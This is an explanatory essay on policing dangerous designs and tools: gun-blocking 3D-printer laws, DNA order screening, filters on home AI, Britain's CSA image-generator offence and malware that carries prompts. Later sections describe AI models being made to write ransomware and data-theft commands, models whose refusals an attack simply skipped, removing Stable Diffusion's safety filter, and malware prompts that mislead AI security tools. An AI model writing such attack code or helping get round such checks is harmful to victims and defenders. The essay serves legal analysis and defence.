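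The separate printer rule in New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines a printer broadly enough to include computer-controlled machines that cut material away, such as the Ghost Gunner. Each machine must have "blocking technology", which stops a job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames, major components and conversion devices such as auto-sears.

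Nobody has yet specified how the algorithm should work. The law gives state agencies 90 days to convene a group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. The state has another nine months to issue rules. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE*, the ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. If every step takes the full time allowed, counting from the day Hochul signed the law, the ban will begin around May 2029. If the experts decide that blocking is "not technologically feasible", the state need not issue any rules until they find that it is feasible.

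Once the ban applies, the attorney general can go to court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by one can sue. Companies that count as gun industry members under state law also face a $5,000 penalty for each product. A buyer who holds both licences can get a printer without the technology only after the attorney general has checked the licences and authorised the sale in writing.

### California's AB 2047

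California's bill initially set firm deadlines. The version legislators considered in June 2026, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), would have required the state's Department of Justice to publish standards by September 2028 and banned the sale of non-compliant printers from December 2029. Manufacturers would have had to attest that each model complied. Sellers would have faced penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and disabling the blocking technology to make guns would have been a crime.

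Legislators dropped the proposed crime in July, and the deadlines, attestations and penalties in August. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), instead makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes industrial standards. From July 2027 the department must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own requirements, and the ban starts a year later. So even if a standard were ready in July 2027, the ban might not begin until July 2030. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban never takes effect unless the state acts again.

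The final version exempts printers used only for making film and theatre props, but it drops the earlier exemptions for machines sold to aerospace, car and engineering companies. It makes selling a non-compliant printer unlawful but sets no penalty. It also protects people who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology, because California's ban on distributing files might otherwise expose them to lawsuits.

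Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 26 September 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that it "stops these weapons at the source" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026). Her claim is premature, because the law does not yet require anything of a printer. Stevenson (*California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, 2026) thinks ASTM is unlikely to write a standard, in which case the bill is "effectively neutered". Stevenson writes for a 3D-printing trade site that opposes such laws, but Stevenson's reading of the bill is correct.

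Manufacturers could also act voluntarily. In July, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to several large printer makers asking for blocking technology, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026).

### How an algorithm would recognise a gun part

Comparing a file's hash with a list of known gun files would fail here, as it does for regenerated pictures, because any small change to the design gives a different hash. Comparing shapes is more useful. STL files, a common type of design file, describe an object's surface as a mesh of triangles. Software can allow for the object's position and orientation, measure features such as its dimensions, holes and curves, and convert these into a set of numbers. It then compares these numbers with those of every part in a library and blocks the print job if any match is close enough. Lieb (2026),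 in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers*, quotes an engineering professor who likened this to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph. Physna, a company that sells shape-matching software, told Lieb that the method is mature and ready for this use.

New York's law authorises the state to build the library from gun files and scans of seized weapons. Printer makers and software developers could use it but not publish its contents. The state would therefore have to distribute the files it wants to keep out of circulation, though to a smaller group it has vetted.

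The check could run in the printer or in the slicer. The June version of California's bill described a printer whose built-in software, or firmware, examines the G-code as it arrives. This is hard because G-code lists movements, so the firmware would have to work out the shape from the path of the nozzle. The other design puts the check in the slicer, where the complete model is available, and makes the printer accept G-code only from that slicer. This makes recognition easier but prevents owners from using other slicers, including the free ones that many hobbyists prefer.

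Both designs have a deeper problem because software cannot determine an object's purpose from its shape. Lieb's examples of likely false alarms are harmless pipes and an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles an auto-sear. The software can also miss real gun parts. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone printing a gun part attached to a model elephant, then separating the two. A looser matching threshold would catch more disguised parts but also block more harmless pipes.

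### A base-rate example

Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if gun parts are a small share of what people print. Suppose a state has 100,000 printers, each of which runs 100 jobs a year, for a total of 10 million jobs. Suppose also that one job in 10,000 is a gun part, which makes 1,000, and that the detector catches 90% of these. All of these figures are invented for illustration. The result depends heavily on how often the detector blocks a harmless job:

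| False-alarm rate | Harmless jobs blocked | Gun parts blocked | Share of blocked jobs that are gun parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 900 | 47% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 blocked jobs are harmless. This may be tolerable if the printer merely refuses the job, since the average owner would lose one print a year. But the errors would fall unevenly. Someone who makes plumbing fittings might be blocked every week, while someone who prints toy dragons might never be. If printers reported blocked jobs to the police, which neither state's law requires, a 1% rate would be indefensible, because officers would have to investigate more than a hundred harmless prints for every gun part.

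The 90% detection rate is also a high estimate once people start to disguise their designs. If it fell to 30%, the detector would catch 300 gun parts and still block the same number of harmless jobs.

### The dispute over blocking

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the technology cannot do what the laws require. Software can recognise banknotes because they have a specific design, but many different shapes can perform the few simple mechanical functions of a gun. Someone determined to print one can alter the file, split it into pieces or build a printer from widely available parts. EFF therefore argues that the main effect would be to monitor and obstruct law-abiding people.

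EFF also objects to the side effects of checking designs. If a printer sends each design to a company's server, the company sees unreleased products and private artwork, and a data breach could expose them. A printer that accepts files only from approved software locks its owner in to the manufacturer. Small manufacturers and open-source projects might be unable to afford a detector. Once printers can refuse designs, governments or companies could also make them block things other than guns. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, mentions protest symbols, spare parts and fan art.

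Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the California bill, replied that the technology already exists and that earlier laws punish people only after they have made a gun. Its examples for the Senate committee include a San Jose teenager arrested with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in his bedroom. The committee also cited a rise of almost 1,000% over five years in the number of printed guns recovered at crime scenes in major cities. The starting number was probably small, but the increase is still evidence that more people are printing guns.

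Opponents and supporters of blocking are concerned with different people. EFF is right that blocking will not stop a skilled gunmaker, and even the industry's Association of 3D Printing, which supports the legislation, told Lieb that "it's not going to work". But supporters need only show that blocking would stop some of the people who download a popular design and press print. The June version of California's bill reflected this more modest aim by requiring standards for false alarms and misses, but not perfect detection. Barros Farrar likewise argues that friction changes behaviour by removing the easy option.

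No one knows how many people the added difficulty would stop, because no state has tried it. The effect would also be gradual, because neither law requires owners to add the technology to printers they already have, and Lieb reports an industry estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. A beginner who wants to print a gun could buy an old printer, or buy one in another state.

Checking designs at the machine does have a legal advantage, because the requirement applies to a product and does not restrict publishers. A law against publishing a file can be challenged on the ground that the file is speech. The Senate committee's analysis still found some First Amendment risk, since the state would be compelling manufacturers to include particular code. It considered the code arguably functional, because it controls what a printer prints, but described the law as unsettled. A company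 that objects to the code would also have to explain what message it carries.

### DNA orders

Researchers who need a particular stretch of DNA usually send the sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. The sequence specifies what to make, but few customers own a machine that can make it. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous ones, asks a specialist to review any match and checks who the customer is.

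This arrangement avoids several of the printer's problems. The customer cannot switch off or modify the supplier's software. When the software raises a false alarm, an employee can ask what the order is for, whereas a hobbyist whose printer blocks a wall hanger has nobody to explain it to. Customers also usually belong to an institution that the supplier can verify. However, a customer refused by one supplier can try another that doesn't screen, and benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory bring back the home printer's problems.

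Screening software has the same trouble with disguised designs. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, changing the sequences while trying to preserve what the proteins do. This produced more than 70,000 variants, which they ran through four screening programs. The programs recognised the original proteins well but missed many of the redesigned ones.

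The researchers told the software's developers before publishing and worked with them on a fix. The updated programs caught on average about 72% of all the variants, and about 97% of those the researchers judged most likely to work. The second figure matters more for safety, because a variant that doesn't work is harmless. But the researchers ran the whole test on computers without making any of the proteins, so estimates of both the danger and the fix's success depend on predictions about which variants would work.

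The team did not publish all of its data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive material and decides who may see it, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous parts. New York plans to treat its library of gun files in a similar way. In both cases, people improving the check need examples of what it should catch, but those examples would also help someone trying to evade it.

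US rules on DNA screening have relied mainly on conditions attached to federal funding. A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, and asked makers of benchtop machines to build in screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen. None of these measures requires suppliers to screen orders from private customers without federal funding. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would close that gap by requiring suppliers to screen.

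The European Commission's draft Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, regardless of who is paying. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the draft before it becomes law.

### Checks on AI run at home

An AI model on a home computer is more like a 3D printer than a DNA supplier, because the user controls the machine. A check could run in the inference software (the program that loads the weights and runs the model), the operating system or the chip. People have tried or proposed checks at each level, though mostly for other purposes.

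Checks in inference software already exist. When Stability AI and its partners released the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, the standard software included a filter that blacked out sexual pictures. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out that it turned each finished picture into a set of numbers and compared them with the numbers for 17 sexual concepts, much as a printer would compare a part with a library. It did not check for violence. Because the software was open source, users could also remove the filter by changing a line or two of code. A law that required filters could bind the organisations that distribute the best-known programs, but an unfiltered copy would work just as well.

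An operating system is harder to modify, particularly on a phone. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software and produced different pictures with the same fingerprint. Privacy groups warned that governments would demand additions to the list, the same objection EFF later raised to gun-blocking printers. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. The system would have missed newly generated images, because they would not be on the list.

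Proposals for controls built into chips concentrate on data centres. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) suggested building security features into the most powerful AI chips so that governments could enforce export controls and limits on very large training runs. That approach depends on how much computing someone does, and a home user who generates one illegal picture does very little. A graphics card also performs the same kinds of multiplication for lawful and unlawful pictures, so it would need much more information than it now receives to tell them apart.

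Nvidia's attempt to restrict one activity on home graphics cards illustrates the difficulty. In 2021 it sold the RTX 3060, a card designed to detect Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and halve its speed. Mining is far easier to detect than the generation of a harmful picture, because it repeats one known calculation for hours. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a version of its software that removed the limit.

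## Britain's offence of making or holding a child sexual abuse image-generator

Filters and other checks fail on a home computer because the owner can remove them. Britain has instead made it a crime to have software built to generate child sexual abuse (CSA) images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the main statute on sexual crime in England and Wales. Section 46A makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers have to bring section 72 into force separately.

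British law already made it a crime to create, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, but it did not cover the models used to generate them. The Home Office explains in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that offenders alter off-the-shelf models for this purpose and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, found an anonymous web page with links to models for generating images of 128 named victims of abuse.

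The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. According to the government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the charity acted on 426 web pages in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024, but those pages held fewer images and videos in total (5,560, down from 6,459). IWF (2026) found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These counts cover only what analysts found online, so they leave out pictures that people generated and kept on their own machines.

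### The made-or-adapted test

A thing is a CSA image-generator if someone "made or adapted" it to produce CSA images or for "facilitating" their production. "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The test is what someone built or altered the thing to do. The ability to produce an illegal image is not enough, and many general image models have that ability once someone removes their safeguards.

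The wording of section 46A closely follows the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which bans carrying an offensive weapon in public. That Act covers articles made for causing injury, such as a knuckleduster, articles adapted for it, such as a deliberately broken bottle, and anything the carrier intends to use to hurt someone, such as a kitchen knife. Section 46A has no equivalent of the third category. Someone who downloads an ordinary image model and plans to misuse it therefore does not possess a generator, although they commit a serious offence when they produce the first image.

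Parliament did not specify how a court should decide what a thing was made for. Judges could look at the thing itself, as they do with a knuckleduster, or at what its maker intended. For a narrow adapter, both approaches will usually give the same answer. The forbidden use need not be the main one. The US ban on DVD-unlocking tools covers a program if it was designed *mainly* to get around a lock. Section 46A has no such qualifier, so a model altered to produce both lawful pornography and abuse images is probably covered.

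The images include photographs, pseudo-photographs (images that look like photographs, however they were made) and "prohibited images", which cover drawings and cartoons. The Scottish version leaves out prohibited images, so an adapter that produces only cartoons could be illegal in England but legal under this offence in Scotland.

### Penalties, defences and internet providers

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to 12 months or more also goes on the sex offenders register. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is guilty too.

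A person accused of possessing a generator has a defence if they were sent it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person accused of possessing or supplying one has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Neither defence is available for making or adapting a generator, presumably because people rarely do so unknowingly. The accused has to prove the defence, which in English law normally means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. That is a heavier burden than section 58 of the Terrorism Act places on someone who claims a reasonable excuse.

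Further defences cover people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for the purposes of criminal proceedings, as well as the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online-safety regulator. No defence is specifically for research or journalism. The crime-prevention defence is not limited to the police, so a university team that studied an adapter to help websites block it might qualify, but the team would have to prove its purpose in court.

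The Act's testing scheme offers more certainty. Previously, anyone who tested whether a model would produce abuse images, including its developer, risked committing the crime of creating them. Ministers can now designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers, who may also check a model's safeguards against extreme pornography and fake intimate images. According to the Home Office, ministers can also let suitable organisations possess CSA image-generators to find out what the generators can do. An independent researcher without a designation would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence.

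Internet companies that only carry data, or store it briefly to speed up delivery, commit no offence. A company that hosts users' files also commits no offence if it did not know what a file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it on finding out. Model-sharing sites can rely on this because the definition of a provider includes any service available over the internet. Section 46A does not require hosts to check for illegal files, and they stay protected as long as they do not know about them. Enforcement against shared adapters will therefore depend heavily on reports from the police, charities and users.

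### When the offence begins

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* begins only when the Secretary of State makes regulations to start it. Section 255 lists the provisions that began when the Act became law and those that began two months later, and section 72 is on neither list. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide, wrongly gives 29 June 2026 as the start date for the whole Act. Another firm's guide, DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), correctly reports that only some provisions began that day.

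The official online text records the provisions that began on that date and marks section 72 as "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force. The 6 November version of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contents page indicates that ministers were still bringing other parts of the Act into force in the autumn. The Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice choose when their own versions of the offence begin. The offence will not apply to conduct before it begins, but still having a generator on that day will count as possession.

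### A model, an adapter, a prompt and a service

A general image model such as SDXL, used in the knight example, is clearly not a CSA image-generator, because Stability AI made it to produce pictures of all kinds. The Home Office states in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A factsheet does not bind a court, and the Act contains no exemption for developers, but for SDXL the wording of the test leads to the same result. The result should be the same even if abuse images slipped into the training data, because nobody put them there to enable the model to produce more. Stanford researchers found such images in 2023 in a collection used for early versions of Stable Diffusion.

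It is less certain whether the offence covers a model that someone has altered to remove every restriction on sexual content, because the maker may have wanted only adult pornography. Prosecutors would need evidence that the maker intended more than that, such as the maker's messages or advertising for the model.

An adapter made to produce abuse images is clearly a generator. It does nothing without a base model, but the word "facilitating" covers it, and the owner can commit the offence without having the base model or having made any pictures. Most disputes will probably be about facts. A defendant might claim that a file with a bland name came in a bundle of hundreds, and a jury would have to decide whether the defendant had cause to suspect what it was.

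A saved prompt is the hardest of the four cases. If someone keeps a text file containing a prompt written to make an ordinary model produce an illegal image, the file is a generator on a literal reading of the law, because it is electronic information made for use in creating that image. Typing the prompt would then be an offence even if the model refused it.

There are good arguments against that reading. Few people would call a sentence an "image-generator", and in *MacDonald v Dextra Accessories* (2005) the House of Lords accepted that Parliament's choice of a defined term can help resolve an ambiguous definition. The Home Office describes the offence's target as models. Courts also tend to resolve a real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But Parliament chose about the widest noun available, and the definition may not be ambiguous at all.

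No court has decided whether the offence covers a prompt, and prosecutors may rarely need a ruling. Anyone who uses a prompt to generate a child sexual abuse image that looks like a photograph commits an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. Anyone who sends the prompt to someone else may be guilty of encouraging or assisting that offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007. The uncertainty matters mainly for someone who has written or saved a prompt but has neither used nor shared it.

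A hosted service built to produce abuse images is a generator, because "thing" includes a service, and its operators are guilty of making and supplying it. If they run it intending to facilitate child sexual abuse, they also commit a separate offence under section 77, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. A general image service that a few customers misuse is in the same position as a general model.

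Sites that let customers run one another's adapters fall between these cases. The protection for hosts covers *storing* a user's file, but these sites also load the file and generate pictures with it. A site that doesn't know what the adapter is for could still argue that it had no cause to suspect. A court will have to settle whether such a site has a defence, and whether a customer with a password "possesses" a service that runs on someone else's computers.

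### Guides, and tools for faking intimate images

Possessing an item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children has been an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2015. The definition left out pseudo-photographs, so it did not cover most guides to generating CSA images with AI, which the IWF had found in circulation by 2023. Section 75 extends the offence to guidance about creating any CSA image. Section 76 creates a Scottish version, which also covers guidance about making a generator and carries a maximum sentence of three years. The official text marks both sections as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

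Like Britain's ban on possessing information useful to terrorists, this offence doesn't require the prosecution to prove that the owner planned to use the guide. In Scotland, an owner has a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason for having it. A bare prompt may fall outside the offence because it instructs a machine rather than advising a person. A collection of prompts with notes on how to use them would probably count as guidance.

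Separate offences protect adults. From 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force the offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult and asking someone else to create one. Section 99 of the 2026 Act adds an offence covering "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary picture of a person into a fake nude. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a third law firm's guide, lists possession as part of this offence. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions only making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply, and the title of the Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), also omits possession. The government is more likely to be right about its own offence. If so, a person may keep a nudification app but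 may not make it, share it or use it to create an intimate image of an adult without consent.

The start date of this offence is also uncertain. In July, DWF listed the offence among the changes already in force, but listed reforms on intimate image abuse as still to come. The Home Office published its guidance on 15 October, which suggests the offence was in force or about to be.

### The Oxford study, and what hosts and payment firms did

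*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives some idea of how many files such laws might affect. Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt examined the metadata (titles, tags, descriptions and download counts) of models on two sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models, mostly on Civitai, that were made to depict particular real people. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. About 96% of the models depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

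Many of the files, which together were downloaded 15 million times, were LoRA adapters. According to the study, making one could take as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

The study measured availability, not harm. Download counts don't show how many people used a model or what they made with it, and some of the models surely produced only harmless images. The made-or-adapted test is also difficult to apply here, because an adapter that reproduces a woman's face can put her in a business suit or in a fake nude, and the file may look the same whichever its maker intended. The study found that many of the models' listings signalled an intention to produce intimate images. Those listings would be useful evidence for a prosecutor, but a maker can easily write a more discreet one.

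The researchers noted that both sites' terms already forbade such models, yet the models stayed up. In May 2025, within weeks of the study, Civitai banned content that depicts real people. It attributed the change to pressure from payment companies and to new laws. Its card processor stopped serving it that month anyway because of the sexual material that remained on the site.

Payment firms could act faster than any prosecutor because they did not have to prove what each adapter was for. They could threaten the whole business, and the site then removed harmless portraits along with the rest. A person who loses a lawful model this way has no First Amendment claim against a payment firm or a website. But in July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face.

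### US law on generated images

The US Constitution may protect possession of some of the images such a generator makes, so an American ban on possessing the generator would face a legal obstacle that Britain's does not. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, mainly because making it involves abusing a child. Congress later extended the ban to pictures that only appeared to show a minor, but the Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The majority reasoned that a computer-generated picture with no real child in it is not a record of abuse, and that the government could not ban it merely because it might encourage an abuser.

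The government had also argued that realistic fakes would let people with real abuse images claim that theirs were computer-generated. The majority refused to suppress lawful speech for that reason. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, but thought the answer might change if technology made it impossible to prosecute people who had real images. In 2002 the government could not name anyone who had escaped conviction by claiming that their images were computer-generated. The risk is more plausible now that people can generate convincing photographs at home.

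*Free Speech Coalition* did not decide whether pictures altered to show an identifiable child are protected speech. Several appeals courts have since upheld convictions for such pictures, reasoning that they harm the child they depict. A generated picture of a recognisable child is therefore far less likely to be protected than one of an imaginary child.

US prosecutors rely on obscenity law when the children depicted are imaginary. In 2003 Congress passed section 1466A of title 18, which bans producing, distributing, receiving or possessing obscene pictures of minors, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, except that a state may not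 punish someone for merely possessing obscene material at home (*Stanley v. Georgia*, 1969). In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to apply that exception to images of real children.

*United States v. Anderegg* concerns whether the exception covers AI-generated images. In 2024 federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg over thousands of images that they say he generated with Stable Diffusion, and alleged that he had sent some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge. He reasoned that *Stanley* protects private possession of obscene images at home and that *Osborne* did not apply because the charge did not depend on a real child. He let stand the charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending obscene material to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit.

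When someone generates pictures at home and shows them to nobody, prosecutors can often prove only private possession. If *Stanley* protects a person who keeps such a picture, a law against keeping the adapter that produced it would be hard to justify as a way of preventing possession. Prosecutors could answer that the man in *Stanley* owned obscene films but had not made them, whereas an adapter is a tool for making pictures. Peterson's decision to let the production charge proceed gives that answer some support. The argument from *Stanley* would fail in England, because possessing the generated picture at home is a crime there.

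## Malware that carries prompts and has a model write its code

It is unclear whether a saved prompt counts as a forbidden tool under Britain's image-generator offence, and the same question arises for malware. Ordinary malware contains harmful code written before the attack. Since 2025, some attackers have instead distributed programs that contain prompts. Once on a victim's computer, such a program sends its prompts to a language model and runs the code or commands it gets back. Many laws against hacking tools date from the 2000s, when legislators had finished programs in mind.

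### The New York University prototype

Ransomware encrypts or steals a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that a New York University team built, consisting of a small program and a set of prompts. An open-weight model on the team's server wrote the code to survey the computer and attack its files, picked out the valuable files, and wrote the ransom note. The team ran the ransomware only in an isolated laboratory. In August 2025 the security company ESET found a copy on a malware-scanning site, named it PromptLock, and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware. The university later explained where it had come from.

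The researchers tested two OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion weights, on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller. Each machine held 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. On average, the larger model identified 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%. The larger model often refused to write code that would read out private files, so that step succeeded in only 10% to 40% of its runs, compared with at least 90% for the smaller model. The refusals did not stop the attack, because the program moved on to the next step. The smaller model was worse at encryption. On the company server, its code ran successfully in eight of ten attempts but implemented the cipher correctly only once. In rare cases, such errors could make files unrecoverable.

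These results show that the method works, but not how well it would work in a real attack. The researchers placed the program on each machine themselves and did not test breaking in, spreading to other computers or negotiating with the victim. However, both models date from 2025, so a current model would probably fail less often.

Each run produced different code, even from identical prompts, so the code would not appear on a list of known malicious files. But the program that carried the prompts could stay the same from one victim to the next, so a scanner could still recognise it. Raz and colleagues also recommend monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files and controlling which AI services a network's computers may contact.

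### LameHug and Google's findings

Attackers had already used the technique in Ukraine. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified emails to government bodies with an attachment disguised as a ministry document, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The attachment contained LameHug, a program that steals documents. It sent fixed text descriptions to a coding model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which returned Windows commands to collect information about the computer and copy files. CERT-UA linked the campaign, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services (Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*). MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, calls it the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack.

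Alibaba's model is open-weight, but LameHug used a copy hosted through Hugging Face. Defenders could therefore look for calls to Hugging Face, which are unusual on most company networks. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, the security vendor's guide to detecting LameHug, also suggests watching for the generated commands and the disguised attachments.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, lists five kinds of malware with new AI features. They include LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, and PromptLock, which it classes as experimental. One of the others, FRUITSHELL, carries prompts only to mislead AI-based security tools. The remaining two both had a model do part of the work:

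- **PROMPTFLUX** shipped with a prompt asking Gemini, Google's hosted model, for code to disguise the malware. Google judged it experimental and unable to compromise a network, and the self-rewriting function was switched off in samples it examined. The program contained an account key and made calls to Gemini, both of which defenders could look for.
- **QUIETVAULT** stole software developers' login tokens in real attacks. It also carried a prompt for AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, which it used to search for more secrets. Defenders could still spot the theft because the malware uploaded the results to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

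In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had increasingly used AI in the last quarter of 2025, and that it had made them more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving victims and developing malware. An attacker who develops malware with a model usually ships a finished program, so the older laws apply without difficulty, but they are harder to apply to prompts that travel with the malware.

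### Who can cut off the model

When a company hosts the model, every request passes through its servers with a key or token that identifies an account. The company can refuse requests or cancel the key, which stops every copy of the malware that depends on that key from receiving code. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and used what it learned to make Gemini better at refusing similar requests. Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because commercial providers block requests for ransomware and suspend the accounts that make them. A provider's records may preserve what the model wrote, which is useful evidence because running the prompt again may produce different code.

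But the company first has to notice the abuse, and LameHug's requests resembled ones a system administrator might make. The attackers also probably used stolen Hugging Face tokens. Cancelling a stolen token cuts off its rightful owner as well as the attacker, who may have other tokens.

No provider can cut off a model that attackers run themselves. OpenAI published the weights that the New York team used, but it cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

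An attacker who runs a model without a provider may still need a separate server to host it. The team's two models took up about 14 GB and 65 GB, far too much for an email attachment, so the malware contacted a server instead. Networks can block such a server, and police can seize it. If the attacker rents it, the hosting company can also shut it down. These controls disappear only if the model runs on the victim's own machine. QUIETVAULT came close to this by using AI tools installed on the victim's computer, but many such tools send their requests to a hosted model, whose provider could still act.

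### Three laws on attack tools

Anyone who uses this malware against a victim commits an ordinary hacking offence, even though a model wrote the code. Laws on attack tools apply before any attack, to people who make, sell or obtain the means to carry one out.

The Budapest Convention is a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 requires its members to criminalise making, selling, distributing and possessing devices, including computer programs, "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or damaging data or systems. Countries may opt out of much of the article. The person must directly intend that someone will use the device for one of those crimes.

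The word "primarily" was a compromise, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty. Prosecutors could hardly ever have proved a case if the article had covered only tools designed exclusively for crime, and guilt would have depended on intent alone if it had covered every tool. The wording usually excludes *dual-use* tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses. Britain's made-or-adapted test for image generators is similar but leaves out "primarily".

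Britain's law on hacking tools is broader than the treaty requires. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply any article intending it to be used for hacking, or to obtain one for that purpose. It is also an offence to supply an article believing it is likely to be used that way, even without wanting it to be. The offence doesn't depend on what the article was designed for, though its design may be evidence of what the supplier intended or believed. The maximum sentence is two years.

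Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since 2007, covers people who prepare a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit one. Security professionals feared that this would include their ordinary tools. In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled that someone must have developed or modified the program with the intention of committing computer crimes, and that this intention must be outwardly visible. A program is not covered just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The intention might show in the program's design, or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use.

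### Program, data or neither

Suppose David writes prompts that make a model produce code for encrypting a stranger's files. He sells them in a text file to a man who plans to extort money from a hospital, and David wants the plan to succeed.

The prompts are certainly data under the treaty. Its definition of computer data, quoted in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, includes any representation of information in a form that a computer can process. But Article 6 covers only devices, programs, and passwords or similar data that give access to a computer, so it would apply more easily to LameHug's stolen tokens than to its prompts.

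David's prompts might still count as a program. The convention describes a program as "suitable to cause a computer system to perform a function", and a prompt can do that once a model is loaded, much as source code can once someone compiles it. The explanatory report says the convention's language is meant to cover future technologies. But unlike source code, a prompt can describe a result and leave the model to work out the steps. The report also says countries should define these offences clearly enough for people to foresee what is criminal, so it is risky to stretch "program" to cover ordinary sentences.

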